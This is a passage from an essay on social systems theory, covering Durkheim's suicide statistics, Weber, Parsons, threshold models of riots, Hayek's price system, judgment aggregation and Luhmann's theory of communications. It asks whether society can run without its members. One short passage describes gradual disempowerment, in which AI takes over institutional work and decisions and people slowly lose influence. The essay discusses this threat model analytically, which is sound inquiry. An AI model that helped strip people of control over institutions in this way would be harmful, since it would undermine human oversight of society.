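# Can society run independently of its members? Social systems theory and AI-driven institutions

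## What it means to say that society runs independently of its members

Social systems theory is the branch of sociology that treats a society, or a large part of it such as its economy or legal order, as a system with regularities of its own. Several of its theorists, along with some philosophers and economists who would not have used the term, have held that a modern society follows a course its members neither choose nor control. This idea is about as old as sociology and has always had more than one meaning. Some mean only that institutions last longer than people, which nobody disputes. Others mean that it makes no difference who the people are, or even whether there are any, and these claims are much harder to show.

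### Four senses of independence

Congress made the dollar the United States' unit of money in the Coinage Act of 1792. Everyone who voted for the act, struck the first coins or took them in payment died long ago, but the dollar is still in use. This is an example of *persistence*, which means that an institution outlives the people in it. The persistence of an institution does not show who controls it. Congress could replace the dollar next year, and a monastery may keep one rule for six hundred years simply because each generation of monks has wanted to keep it.

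Persistence concerns only how long an institution lasts. The other three senses each claim more, because they concern what the members can do to it. *Unintendedness* means that collective outcomes arise which no member chose or wanted. Dollar prices can rise by a tenth in a year without any shopkeeper, employer or central banker aiming for that, because the rise results from the prices, wages and interest rates they set separately. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodological Individualism* retells a more everyday example from the economist Friedrich Hayek. Someone crosses a wood by the easiest way and treads down the undergrowth a little. This makes the way slightly easier for the next walker, who also takes it, and after enough walkers there is a path that nobody planned.

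*Closure* is the claim that the course of a society depends only on society-level facts, whoever its members are. Closure would hold for the dollar if the money supply, economic output, the law and other such facts settled next year's price level, no matter which people held the notes. It does not hold for Hayek's path, because walkers with longer legs, or with mules, would have made a different one. An outcome that nobody intended may therefore still depend on every detail of the people who produced it.

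*Dispensability*, the strongest sense, means that the institution could keep operating without any people taking part. Closure does not imply dispensability. For example, a football league may run the same way whichever players the clubs sign, but it still needs players.

The senses are ordered from the one that takes least away from the members to the one that takes most, but they do not form a chain of logical entailments. A bank run is unintended, since the depositors who empty the bank would all rather it stayed solvent, but it may not persist beyond a day. An institution that could run without people may still do exactly what the people in it tell it to do, for as long as it has any. Evidence for one sense is therefore not evidence for another, and the tradition's founding argument moves rather quickly from one to the next.

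### Durkheim's suicide rates

The argument comes from Émile Durkheim, a founder of academic sociology in France. *The Rules of Sociological Method* (Durkheim, 1982; first published in French in 1895) defined the subject matter of sociology as *social facts*, which are ways of acting, thinking and feeling that exist outside the individual and can constrain him. A court may enforce the constraint by annulling a contract, or people may enforce it just by laughing at someone who wears the wrong clothes. Some constraints need no one to enforce them. A manufacturer is free to use the methods of the previous century, but he will go bankrupt if he does. Durkheim wrote that nobody forces a Frenchman to speak French or to pay in the legal currency, and yet he cannot do otherwise.

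Social facts in this sense need only persist and have some power over individuals. Durkheim went further two years later in *Suicide* (1897), which opens with the yearly number of suicides in six European states from 1841 onwards. France had 3,583 suicides in 1849, 3,596 in 1850 and 3,598 in 1851. Relative to its average, the French suicide rate changed from year to year about half as much as the general death rate. But the differences between countries were large and lasting. In the years 1874 to 1878 Saxony had 334 suicides per million inhabitants and Italy had 38, and over three successive periods none of the eleven countries compared moved more than two places in the ranking.

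In the third book of *Suicide*, Durkheim argued from these numbers that the causes that fix the number of suicides must be "independent of individuals". The people who kill themselves in a given year do not know one another, and those who do so the next year will be different people. The population of Paris renews itself fast, yet its share of French suicides hardly changes. An army replaces all its personnel within a few years, but the military suicide rate changes only slowly. One generation also cannot teach the next how many suicides to commit. Durkheim concluded that each society has a collective inclination to suicide, a force as real as a physical one, which acts on its members from outside.

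Durkheim considered two explanations for why a country's suicide rate stays stable. The Belgian statistician Adolphe Quételet had attributed stable social statistics to an "average man", whose traits change slowly because most of the population shares them. Durkheim answered that the average man does not kill himself. With 150 suicides per million, the average inclination to suicide would be 0.00015, too weak to cause a single death. The second explanation was that bankruptcies, unhappy marriages and the like recur in the same numbers each year and drive the same number of people to despair. Durkheim replied that this did not explain why a country has the same number of bankruptcies every year while its neighbour steadily has a different number.

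The stability from year to year is weaker evidence than Durkheim took it to be. Suppose that every person in France had a small chance of suicide, independently of everyone else, and that the expected total was 3,000 a year. Successive years would then differ by about 60 on average through chance alone. The actual differences between 1841 and 1846 were 52, 154, 47, 109 and 20, an average of 76. Large numbers of unconnected people can produce steady totals without any force coordinating them. The death rate is more erratic mainly because an epidemic strikes many people at once (two of its peaks in Durkheim's table, 1849 and 1854, were cholera years in France). The suicide total also didn't stay steady for long, rising from 2,814 in 1841 to 5,114 in 1869. Durkheim attributed such shifts to changes in the society itself, which may be right but makes his claim hard to refute.

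The arithmetic does not explain why the average chance of suicide stayed nearly nine times higher in Saxony than in Italy while the inhabitants of both came and went. But this persistent gap does not establish closure. The recruits who replace a cohort of French soldiers come from the same villages and schools and go through the same barracks, so turnover changes the individuals but leaves the kinds of people much the same. Durkheim's figures support the view that a suicide rate does not depend on *which* individuals make up a society, but they do not show that it is independent of what those individuals are *like*. A formal test of closure has to separate the two.

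Durkheim never claimed that society could do without its members. In *Suicide*, he grants that individuals are the only active forces in society. Roads, buildings and written laws do outlast the people who made them and act on later generations from outside, but he added that a legal code would have no effect without people to understand it and put it into practice.

### Weber's objection

Max Weber, Durkheim's German contemporary, thought that this way of talking reversed the proper order of explanation. In a letter quoted in Van Bouwel's *Dimensions of the Methodological Individualism/Holism Debate*, he says that he became a sociologist to put an end to the use of collectivist notions. He gives his reasons in *Definition of Sociology*, from the opening chapter of *Economy and Society* (1922). Sociology aims to understand actions, which means grasping the motives behind them, and only individuals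 have motives. A lawyer may treat a state or a company as a person with rights and duties, but for the sociologist there is "no such thing as a collective personality which 'acts'". A scientist studying the cells of a body can only record how they function together, while a sociologist can also ask people's reasons for acting, and Weber saw no reason to give up that advantage.

Weber thought that collective ideas affect what people do. People carry the idea of the state in their heads and act on it, and on his account the existence of a modern state consists in large part in their doing so. The same is true of the dollar. A shop assistant accepts the note because she expects the next person to accept it from her. Weber could therefore easily accept persistence, and also unintendedness, since people who act for reasons often bring about things they had no reason to want.

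Weber's objection to closure is less direct than it looks. He allowed that some statistical regularities could hold with great precision even though nobody can interpret them, but he called these incomprehensible and would not count them as finished sociology. So the Saxon suicide rate might be as constant as Durkheim said, and might even be the same whoever lived in Saxony, and Weber would still object that no one yet understood it. That objection concerns explanation and does not bear on whether the people of Saxony could have changed the rate.

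### Parsons and the functional subsystems

The American sociologist Talcott Parsons started in the 1930s with an action theory like Weber's, but his later work was much closer to Durkheim's. In his mature theory, every system of action must perform four functions: adapting to its surroundings, attaining goals, integrating its parts and maintaining its cultural pattern. McGraw Hill's *Integrative Efforts* describes the four subsystems that perform these functions in a whole society. The economy handles adaptation by producing and allocating goods. The political system sets goals and mobilises resources for them. Law and similar institutions, which Parsons grouped as the "societal community", integrate society's parts. Families and schools, the "fiduciary system", pass on values.

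In *Action Systems and Social Systems*, Parsons (1971) takes his most important step for the question of independence by placing individuals' personalities outside the social system, in its environment, alongside culture and the human organism. He added that if the properties of interaction could be derived from the properties of the people interacting, social systems would be mere by-products. He rejected that view, using Durkheim's phrase to call society a reality *sui generis*, of its own kind.

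Placing personalities in the environment of the social system is a decision about how to describe a society, not a claim that society can do without its members. Parsons warned that neither the social system nor the personality is a concrete thing. They are two ways of sorting what goes on when people deal with one another, and they overlap in roles. A father belongs to a family's system of roles and is also a particular man, and he still influences his family even if a theorist classifies his personality separately. The German sociologist Niklas Luhmann took up this division in his theory of society as a system of communications and drew it far more sharply.

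Critics accused Parsons of building a preference for order and equilibrium into the scheme. In *It's Not What You Think*, Lidz and Staubmann (2018) reply that the four functions in the scheme's later form are abstract dimensions, which fit a society under stress as well as a stable one. If they are right, the theory also predicts less. Schools pass on values, but that fact doesn't explain why anyone keeps them open. Weber had made the same point about functional analysis in general. He considered it indispensable preparation, but thought the real inquiry starts with the motives that lead people to keep an institution going.

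### How social facts depend on individuals

Philosophers have since split the dispute into questions that Durkheim and Weber did not distinguish, and the discussion below relies on four terms from that work.

*Supervenience* is a relation of dependence. Social properties supervene on individual ones if nothing can change at the social level unless something changes among individuals. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodological Holism in the Social Sciences* gives the example of a football club, which cannot turn into a golf club while all its members go on believing, wanting and doing exactly what they did before.

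*Emergence* is the appearance, in a whole, of properties that its parts lack on their own. A string quartet, for example, can give a harmonised performance, which no single player can. This mild form of emergence is common and fairly unproblematic, since anyone who knew everything about the four players, including how each listens to the others, could work out what the quartet would do. By contrast, Understanding Society's *Methodological individualism today* (2012) defines strong emergence as the claim that some social properties could not be derived, even in principle, from full knowledge of the individuals.

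*Methodological individualism*, the general form of Weber's rule, requires that social phenomena be explained through individuals' actions and the beliefs and aims behind them. Hayek's example was the price of wheat. A statistician may find that the price moves with the date of the first frost, but this makes sense only once one sees that farmers have less wheat to sell and buyers are bidding against each other for it. *Methodological holism* holds that explanations in terms of social phenomena are sometimes indispensable, such as explaining a rise in crime by a rise in unemployment. Nearly all holists today are moderates who want both kinds of explanation.

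Both doctrines are about how to explain society, and neither settles what exists. Van Bouwel uses the term "ontological fallacy" for the argument, common among individualists, that a society must be explained in terms of people because it consists of people. Likewise, a holist about explanation need not believe that a society exists over and above its members.

An older, stronger form of holism holds that nations and social structures have causal powers that *override* those of individuals, so that a nation moves towards its goal and its people have no influence on that movement. Commentators often ascribe this view to Comte, Hegel and Marx. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it has very few adherents today, and one important reason is supervenience, the idea that there can be no social change without some change among individuals. If that is right, it is hard to see what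 it would mean for a society to override its members.

Closure is compatible with supervenience. Supervenience means that two societies alike in every individual must also be alike socially, but it allows societies with different individuals to be socially alike, and under closure two such societies would go on alike. The philosophers Christian List and Kai Spiekermann have defended this possibility most carefully. They count as the cause of an event whatever systematically makes a difference to it. They suggest that the Copenhagen climate summit failed at least partly because there were so many parties and no common interest. It would still have failed with somewhat different delegates, but it might not have failed without so many parties with clashing interests. So the cause was this social property rather than the exact set of people who embodied it. Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit argue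 similarly about unemployment and crime. If the particular people who turned to crime had not done so, others in the same position would have. Leon Goldstein, a holist of the 1950s whom Van Bouwel quotes, wrote that when institutions change, who the people are is "not relevant to the problem".

The word "somewhat" matters because List and Spiekermann's case holds only for delegates a little unlike the real ones. If the delegates had been ready to commit their countries whatever the others did, the summit would have turned out differently. Neither supervenience nor the analysis of causes determines how different the delegates could be before the outcome changes. This kind of closure holds only within a range of such differences, and how wide that range is in a given society is an empirical question that philosophers' examples cannot answer.

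### One member and all members

When Durkheim says that social facts are external to the individual, he means external to each member of society taken separately, a point his readers have sometimes missed. Each member finds the currency, the language and the law already there and cannot change them alone, but all the members together may still be able to.

People can change an institution by voting even when none of them could change it alone, as happened with Durkheim's own example, the French currency. No one in France in 1895 could have avoided the franc. In September 1992 French voters approved, by about 51 per cent to 49, the treaty that provided for a common European currency, and in February 2002 the franc ceased to be legal tender. Durkheim's observation still held, because the millions who had voted against the treaty had to pay in euros like everyone else.

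A social change can also be beyond the power of members acting either alone or together. Supervenience means that every social change involves some change among individuals, but they may be unable to find the right change, agree on it and carry it out. France could abolish its currency through its parliament, a treaty and its central bank, but the French have no comparable means of abolishing the French language. Whether a society is out of its members' control therefore depends a good deal on their means of acting together, so sociology's extensive evidence that individuals are powerless on their own does not settle the question.

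AI has revived the question because it might remove institutions' need for people. So far, institutions have needed people to do their work, so enough people could always stop an institution by refusing. If machines can do that work and make the decisions too, institutions could in practice run without people. People could then lose influence step by step, without any sudden takeover, which some writers call gradual disempowerment.

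## How individual choices produce outcomes that nobody chose

A crowd, market, industry or court can produce a result that none of its members intended. Social theorists have often taken such results as a sign that society runs itself, but the mechanisms behind them differ a good deal in how much depends on individual members. In some cases one person acting differently would have changed the outcome, while in others almost anyone in the same position would have done the same thing.

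### Thresholds

Many decisions depend on how many other people have already made them. Workers hesitate to join a strike with three strikers, and people sit through a dull lecture until enough others have walked out. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, the sociologist Granovetter (1978) gave each person a *threshold*, the number or proportion of others who must act before that person does. At that point, the benefits of joining begin to outweigh the drawbacks for that person. Someone with strong grievances and little fear of arrest has a lower threshold for joining a riot than a respectable citizen does.

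Granovetter's main example is a crowd of 100 people in a square. One of them has a threshold of 0 and will riot even if nobody else does. Another has a threshold of 1, and so on up to 99. The first person breaks a window. One rioter is enough for the person with threshold 1 to join, two are enough for the person with threshold 2, and the riot grows until all 100 have joined. If the person with threshold 1 is replaced by someone with threshold 2, the first person still breaks the window, but everyone else now needs to see at least two rioters before joining, so the riot ends with one person.

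The average threshold has risen from 49.5 to 49.51. Granovetter suggests that newspapers would report a crowd of radicals in the first case and a lone troublemaker among solid citizens in the second, although 99 of the 100 people are the same.

Let *F*(*x*) be the share of the crowd with a threshold of *x* or less, and *r*(*t*) the share rioting at step *t*. Then *r*(*t* + 1) = *F*(*r*(*t*)), and the riot stops growing when *F*(*r*) = *r*. In the first crowd, the number of people willing to riot stays one ahead of the number rioting until everyone has joined. In the second, the two numbers are equal once one person is rioting, so the riot stops there. The effect does not require evenly spaced thresholds. If thresholds follow a bell curve with the average held at 25, the final number of rioters rises gradually to about six as the standard deviation increases, then jumps to nearly 100 when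 the standard deviation reaches about 12.2.

Nobody in the first crowd chose a riot of 100 people, and the last person to join would have stayed out of any smaller one. Yet the outcome depended on the person with threshold 1, and on the others too. If the person with threshold 50 had needed 51 companions, the riot would have stopped at 50 people. The fact that nobody intended an outcome therefore does not imply closure.

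The second crowd is much closer to closure. Any 99 people with thresholds of 2 or more could replace the bystanders, and there would still be one broken window. In both crowds, the outcome depends on the mix of thresholds and not on who has which, a distinction that Durkheim's suicide figures could not settle. Friendship removes even this limited independence, because the outcome then also depends on who knows whom. When Granovetter and his colleagues simulated crowds in which friends' behaviour counted for more than strangers', the riot of 100 most often shrank to a single rioter. The crowd that began with one rioter rarely exceeded five or ten.

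Chance matters more in these crowds than it did in the suicide totals, because when people respond to one another, chance differences can grow instead of cancelling out. If every threshold from 0 to 99 per cent is equally common in a large city, and crowds of 100 gather at random, about 37 per cent of the crowds will contain nobody with a threshold of 0, so nothing happens. Another 14 per cent will contain one such person but nobody who would join a single rioter. About half the crowds will therefore produce at most one rioter, while the rest may produce a large riot, with no change in the city's population.

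In real crowds, the outcome may depend less on exactly who is present. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) found that a little randomness in individual behaviour reduces this dependence in the model, which makes the outcome more predictable. In the second crowd, for example, if any one bystander joins on impulse, there are two rioters. The people waiting for two then join in, and the riot grows to 100 after all.

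There is also a little evidence from outside the model. Granovetter reports a test by Dozier, who had records of when women in 23 Korean villages first adopted family planning between 1964 and 1973. Dozier used 18 of the villages to work out how women's characteristics related to their thresholds, then predicted adoption in the other five. Where the characteristics explained more than half of the variation in thresholds, the threshold model predicted far better than standard statistical methods, and where they explained less, it did worse. Granovetter advises caution because nobody could have measured some of those characteristics before the period began, which makes them doubtful as explanations.

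Thresholds also don't measure whether people like the result. The sociologist David Matza interviewed delinquent boys and found that most of them didn't think it was right to break the law and didn't particularly want to. None could admit this without losing status, so each had a low threshold for joining in when the others stole a car.

McKenzie's *Emergence* (2025), a survey that runs from physics to sociology, describes problems such as poverty and political polarisation as products of many interacting parts, often unanticipated and "resistant to control". The riot shows that an outcome can be unanticipated without being resistant to control. Almost anyone in the first crowd could have limited the riot by holding back a moment longer, but they had no reason to and did not know that so much depended on them.

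### Prices

People in a market respond to prices, and the result can be orderly and useful although nobody designed it. Friedrich Hayek, who also gave the example of the path through the wood, called such a result a spontaneous order. *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (Hayek, 1945) starts from the fact that no single person has all the knowledge an economy runs on. A shipper knows of a half-empty steamer, an estate agent knows of a newly vacant house, and a manager knows of an idle machine. Such knowledge goes out of date quickly, and statistics compiled for a central planner omit it because they lump together things that differ in place and quality.

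Suppose a tin mine closes, or someone finds a new use for tin. In either case tin becomes scarcer and its price rises. Firms that use tin don't need to know which happened, since the higher price is reason enough to use less. Some switch to substitutes, whose prices then rise as well, and the users of those substitutes look for other materials. Tens of thousands of people, each trying to save money, end up saving tin without an order from anyone, and perhaps only a handful know the cause.

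This kind of order is not closed, because prices depend on what particular people know and do. A tin user needs to know only the price, but a geologist who finds a new seam can lower it. Hayek wanted to leave decisions to "the man on the spot" because individuals know different things, and his argument would fail if it made no difference who they were.

Hayek also observed that economic totals are much steadier than the transactions behind them, which bears on Durkheim. He denied that large numbers explain this, since he thought there were too few transactions for chance variations to cancel out. He thought goods keep flowing because people keep making adjustments, "by B stepping in at once when A fails to deliver". He gives no figures, so it is hard to say how much of the steadiness comes from adjustment and how much from averaging. Still, if he is even partly right, a steady total is poor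 evidence that individuals do not matter, because their adjustments may keep it steady.

Hayek claimed less about human welfare than his tone suggests. He called the price system a "marvel" and admitted he chose the word to shock. He claimed that people move in the right direction, meaning that they economise on what has become scarce. He granted that the adjustments are probably never perfect and that the system works less well when prices are rigid. He also denied that the system that happened to develop must be the one best suited to modern civilisation. He said nobody had yet designed an alternative that kept certain valued features, above all people's freedom to choose their pursuits and use their own knowledge.

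Even a perfectly working price reflects only what people are able and willing to pay. If a toymaker outbids a clinic for the last of the tin, the price system is still working correctly. The price also leaves out the harm a smelter does to people living downwind, unless a law makes the owner pay for it. A spontaneous order may therefore serve people well or badly, depending on who can pay and who is harmed.

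Hayek concluded from this that planners should be modest. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thought that people who talk about "the unemployment rate" or "inflationary pressures" can forget that these terms describe the net effect of millions of decisions, and so overestimate their power to steer those decisions. That is a fair warning against attempts at precise control, but the tin example shows how a government can exert rough control. Users respond to a higher price whatever its cause, so a tax on tin will make them use less of it, just as a mine closure would.

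### Competition

Rivals can push one another into a situation they would all pay to escape. Imagine two shops in a town, both closed on Sundays and each making a profit of $10,000 a week. Opening on Sunday costs a shop $2,000 in wages. It brings no new business to the town, but a shop that opens alone takes $4,000 worth of business from the other.

| Weekly profit | B stays closed | B opens |
|---|---|---|
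| **A stays closed** | A 10, B 10 | A 6, B 12 |
| **A opens** | A 12, B 6 | A 8, B 8 |

If B stays closed, A earns 12 by opening and 10 by staying closed. If B opens, A earns 8 by opening and 6 by staying closed. So A opens whatever B does. B reasons the same way, and both earn 8 when they could have earned 10 if both had stayed closed. Both owners may foresee this result and open anyway.

Game theorists call this pattern the prisoner's dilemma, and it also occurs outside shops. Farmers each keep planting even when they would all profit from a smaller harvest. The economist Mancur Olson pointed out that members of a large group who would all benefit from lobbying may do none, since each would rather leave the work to the others. Firms that adopt AI because their rivals have done so may face the same payoff structure.

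Competition can come closer to closure than a riot or a tin market does, because it can make the owners' characters irrelevant. Suppose the owner of shop A is devout and refuses to work on Sundays. She earns 6 while her rival earns 12, and if she needs 7 to stay in business, someone less devout will soon take over the premises. Durkheim's old-fashioned manufacturer went bankrupt for the same reason. In both cases, owners whose convictions put them at a disadvantage leave the trade without changing their minds. But this selection is only as strong as the penalty, so an owner who can live on 6 can keep closing on Sundays.

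The owners can also escape together if the town council fines any shop 3 for each Sunday it opens. Opening alone then brings in 9, less than the 10 each shop earns when both stay closed. If the rival opens, opening too brings in 5, less than the 6 from staying closed. Both shops therefore close, neither pays the fine, and each earns 10 again, even though the owners' preferences haven't changed. Neither owner could have achieved this alone. They needed a council able to make and enforce the rule, and competing countries have no such council above them.

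Competition of this kind can leave all the competitors worse off while benefiting others. Shoppers may be glad of longer opening hours, and farmers who fail to restrict their harvests make bread cheaper. For the same reason, competition can prevent a powerful group from getting its way. Some Marxists explained unemployment by saying that capitalists keep a reserve of jobless workers to hold wages down. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts, the philosopher Jon Elster asked why any single capitalist would cooperate. A firm that stops hiring while another worker would still bring in a profit gives up that profit, and most of the benefit from lower wages goes to its rivals. An outcome may therefore be in "the interests of capital" and still not happen. This counts against any theory in which a social system brings about whatever would serve it, with no explanation of why the people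 involved would do their part.

A payoff table shows what follows from the assumed payoffs, but it cannot show that the assumptions are correct. Sunday opening might attract new customers from the next town, and two owners who face each other every week might learn to hold back from opening. Granovetter objected that the players in such tables are all alike and decide at the same moment. In a trade with fifty shops, some owners would open at once and others only after half the street had done so, so the result would again depend on thresholds. Imitation among rivals does not prove that they are trapped either, because firms also copy good ideas.

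### Voting

Courts and committees have an agreed procedure for turning their members' opinions into a common view. That view may not be one that most members hold, and a case from the legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager shows why. Christian List's online introduction *Paradoxes* describes the case. Three judges must decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. Under the law, he is liable if and only if the contract forbade a certain action and he did it.

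| | The contract forbade the action | The defendant did it | He is liable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge's views are consistent, but a majority accepts each of the two premises and a majority rejects the conclusion that follows from them. If the judges vote on the verdict, the defendant wins. If they vote on the premises and derive the verdict from the results, he loses, although two of the three judges think he should have won. If liability required three conditions and each judge rejected a different one, each condition would pass by two votes to one, and the court would hold the defendant liable even though all three judges thought he was not.

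List and Philip Pettit proved in 2002 that the trouble does not lie with majority voting in particular. Their theorem concerns groups that must answer logically connected questions, and it sets four conditions that a fair procedure might meet:

1. It works for any combination of consistent individual opinions.
2. It always gives the group a complete and consistent set of answers.
3. It gives every member's opinions equal weight.
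4. It settles each question by the members' opinions on that question alone, and in the same way for every question.

No procedure meets all four. List and Pettit's *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (2004) compares this result with Kenneth Arrow's earlier theorem about voting on three or more alternatives. Mongin's *Judgment Aggregation* (2018) calls it the first of many such impossibility results.

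List and Pettit build their case for group agency on this theorem. A group cannot act on contradictory judgments, so it has to give up one of the other conditions, and they think the fourth is usually the best one to drop. *Five elements of group agency* (Pettit, 2023) describes a simple way to do this. The members vote on each question as it comes up and check the result against their earlier votes. If some votes conflict, they discuss which one to reverse. Whichever they choose, the group then holds a view that a majority voted against.

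Nobody can therefore infer the group's view on a question from its members' views on that question. List and Pettit's *Group agency and supervenience* (2006) says there is "nothing mysterious" in this. The group's judgments still supervene on its members' contributions, but they depend on the members' whole sets of opinions taken together rather than proposition by proposition.

Pettit defines an agent as anything that pursues its goals across varying circumstances, guided by some representation of those circumstances. Strangers on a beach who form a human chain to reach a drowning child act together, but they have no settled way of deciding what they would do if the child were on a crumbling cliff instead. A company has a settled way of making such decisions, and keeps it when its staff change. In *Collective Wisdom*, List similarly distinguishes a random crowd of pedestrians, which is not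 an agent, from an expert panel or a court, which can be. The 100 rioters are not an agent by this standard either, even if they look united.

An individualist can reply that people designed these procedures and can change them. The court's opinion about the contract is only the result of applying its rules to the three judges' opinions, and a different rule would have produced the opposite verdict. Pettit concedes much of this. He argues that a group agent can operate only with the intentional acquiescence of its members, and that the group may have to dissolve if their votes conflict and nobody will revise one. Group agency therefore doesn't show that a group can do without its members. But Pettit adds that acquiescence need not be voluntary. Workers may go along with a company because they would otherwise starve, and the company then depends on them even though they have little say in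 what it does.

Lars Moen's *Groups as fictional agents* (2025) takes the individualist case further, arguing that group agency is at best a useful fiction because the real agents are the individuals interacting inside the group. Strategic voting gives this view some support. Suppose the court votes on the premises, and Judge 2 cares mainly about the verdict. She believes the contract forbade the action, but she also thinks the defendant should win, and he will if she votes against that premise. If she does, explaining the court's finding requires knowing what she wanted, and it would be misleading to describe the court as reasoning from its premises.

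How much this explains depends on the group. Judge 2 must have a fair idea of how her colleagues will vote and be willing to misstate her opinion, which is harder if she has to publish her reasons. When members answer honestly, the procedure affects the outcome in a way that their separate opinions on the verdict do not explain, and List and Pettit's description is more useful.

The individualist is right that the members, or whoever has authority over them, can replace the procedure, but the theorem shows that any replacement will have some fault. If the judges vote on verdicts, their court will sometimes accept every ground for liability and still deny liability. If they vote on the grounds, it will sometimes reach verdicts that most of them reject. They could instead give one judge's opinion extra weight or leave some questions undecided, but those are faults too.

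## Luhmann's theory of society as a system of communications

For List and Pettit, a court is a group of judges, even when it reaches a verdict that most of them reject. The German sociologist Niklas Luhmann (1927–1998) held instead that a court consists of communications, such as claims, pleas, rulings and appeals, and that the judges belong to its surroundings. He thought the same about society as a whole. Many readers have taken this to mean that society could do without people, which would make Luhmann the clearest defender of dispensability.

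Luhmann trained as a lawyer, worked at an administrative court in Lüneburg and later in a state ministry, and spent 1960–61 at Harvard with Parsons. He kept Parsons's decision to place personalities outside the social system, but for quite different reasons, which he set out mainly in chapters 4–6 of *Social Systems* (1984; English translation 1995).

### What a communication is

Luhmann described a communication as a combination of three selections, which he called information, utterance and understanding. He rejected the common picture of communication as handing a message from speaker to hearer, because a speaker who tells someone a piece of news still has it, and the hearer may understand it quite differently.

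Suppose a woman at a bus stop tells a stranger that the last bus has gone. The *information* is the fact she selects from everything she could have mentioned. The *utterance* is her telling him in those words at that moment, when she could have kept quiet or pointed at the timetable. *Understanding* occurs when the stranger distinguishes the two, noticing both that the bus has gone and that she is telling him so. If he only sees her look at her watch and walk off, he may learn the same fact, but she has not communicated with him.

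So a communication is complete only once someone other than the speaker has understood it. Luhmann counted misunderstanding as a kind of understanding, so the woman's remark is still a communication if the stranger mistakes it for a complaint about the bus company. Whether to believe her is a separate choice, which he makes after the communication is complete.

That further choice is one reason communications lead to more communications. The stranger can accept the remark ("Let's share a taxi, then") or reject it ("No, there's another at midnight"), and either answer continues the conversation. The other reason is that the woman cannot observe his thoughts, so only his reply shows her how he understood her. If he asks "Which bus?", she has something to clear up. He may also put in his earphones instead of answering, which ends the conversation.

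Luhmann thought of communications as events that vanish as soon as they happen. A conversation therefore exists only as long as one remark follows another. He applied the same reasoning to larger systems, so if people stopped filing claims, giving rulings and lodging appeals, the legal system would cease to exist rather than sit idle.

This is also where Luhmann disagreed with Weber, whose basic unit was the individual's action. The stranger's understanding is not something the woman does, so her action alone cannot amount to a communication. Luhmann granted that people constantly talk as if it did, as when they say "she told me the bus had gone" and credit the whole event to one person. He considered this a necessary simplification, because people need to know whom to answer and whom to blame.

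### Autopoiesis, from cells to society

Luhmann's account of how such a system sustains itself comes from biology. In a 2002 interview with Bernhard Pörksen, the Chilean biologist Humberto Maturana described how he arrived at the idea in 1963. He was in a friend's laboratory, sketching on the blackboard how DNA helps make proteins while proteins, acting as enzymes, help make DNA. The sketch formed a circle, and he decided that this circularity made living things separate and autonomous. A car, by contrast, has a purpose outside itself, transporting people.

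Around 1970, a friend told Maturana about Don Quixote's dilemma between *praxis*, living as a knight, and *poiesis*, producing books about knights. Drawing on the second word, Maturana and his colleague Francisco Varela called the circular kind of production *autopoiesis*, or self-production.

Their standard example is a cell. Its molecules react and produce more molecules, which keep the same network of reactions going. Some of these molecules form the membrane, without which, Maturana told Pörksen, everything would drift apart into a molecular soup. The cell is open to matter from outside, but closed in the sense that its own reactions produce the parts that carry out those reactions.

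According to *Sistemas, sociología y constructivismo en el debate entre Maturana y Luhmann* (Becerra and Giordano, 2019), Luhmann adapted the idea of autopoiesis in two steps. He first removed everything specific to life, which left the general notion of a system that produces its own elements out of its own elements. He then identified the elements of a social system as communications. This changed the idea a good deal. Communications disappear at once, unlike molecules, which last for some time. The limits of a social system depend on which communications connect with which, rather than on a membrane in physical space like a cell's.

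*Operational closure* is Luhmann's claim that a social system continues only through its own operations, which are communications. If one of two people talking has a heart attack, the conversation may break off or change completely, but the heart attack is not a turn in it. The conversation continues only if someone says something, such as "Call a doctor." In *Ecological Communication* (1986), Luhmann applied this to pollution, arguing that dying fish have no social effect as long as nobody communicates about them. Taken literally, this goes too far, since a poisoned river may kill the people who would have reported it. Elsewhere he allowed that the environment can disturb or even destroy a system, though it cannot supply the system with communications.

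### A court ruling and a payment

A farmer notices that her well water smells of solvent. She has a chemist test it, sues the factory next door, wins, and receives $50,000. In Luhmann's account of modern society, which he worked out in separate books on the economy, science, law and other fields, these events involve three *function systems*, parts of society that each specialise in one kind of problem. Each system has a *code* with two values, and rules that Luhmann called *programmes* determine which value applies.

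| System | Code | Programmes | In the farmer's case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science | true / false | theories and methods | The chemist reports that the solvent in the well matches the factory's |
| Law | legal / illegal | statutes and precedents | The judge rules that the factory broke the law and must pay |
| Economy | payment / non-payment | prices and budgets | The factory's owner transfers $50,000 |

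The ruling belongs to the law because it connects to other legal communications. It answers a claim, applies a statute and cites earlier rulings. The factory's owner can appeal against it, and later courts can cite it. None of this would be true of a remark the judge made at dinner the night before, even if she used the same words. Tiredness during the hearing or dislike of the factory's owner may well influence her, but she cannot give either as a ground in her judgment.

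The chemist's finding counts for the court only as evidence. A judge may refuse to hear a sound analysis because the farmer's lawyer submitted it too late, and chemists will still regard it as true. If another laboratory refutes the finding, it remains part of science, because the code of science includes both true and false. Becerra and Giordano point out that for Luhmann even falsehood has a function in science.

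The payment settles a legal debt and is also an economic event. The factory's owner now has $50,000 less to spend, and the farmer has $50,000 more. She can pay a driller for a new well, and the driller can pay his workers. Each payment enables the recipient to make another, much as each ruling gives later courts something to cite.

*Structural coupling* is the lasting dependence of one self-producing system on another outside it. Luhmann also took this term from Maturana, and applied it to relations such as that between law and the economy. People would seldom pay in advance if no court enforced contracts, and courts could not award damages if there were no money. Yet on Luhmann's account the two systems remain separate. Paying a judge may get the factory's owner the ruling he wants, but the payment cannot be its legal basis.

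Unlike Parsons, who listed four functions, Luhmann had no fixed list, and he denied that any function system coordinates the others from above. If parliament bans the solvent, courts still have to interpret the ban, and the factory's owner may treat the fine as one more cost. Luhmann was therefore sceptical about political steering, and he and the philosopher Jürgen Habermas disputed for years whether citizens can still direct society as a whole. But politics can still steer systems that have separate codes. A high enough fine will make the factory switch to another solvent.

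Operational closure is also different from closure, the claim that a society's course depends only on society-level facts. Another judge might have believed the factory's expert and dismissed the farmer's claim. The dismissal would have been just as much a legal operation, and later courts would have cited it instead. Luhmann more or less conceded this point in lectures published after his death, saying that the ability to connect one operation with another is not enough to produce the system's next state. His theory allows different judges to rule differently, but implies that only a legal communication can continue the case, whoever the judge is.

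### Why people belong to the environment

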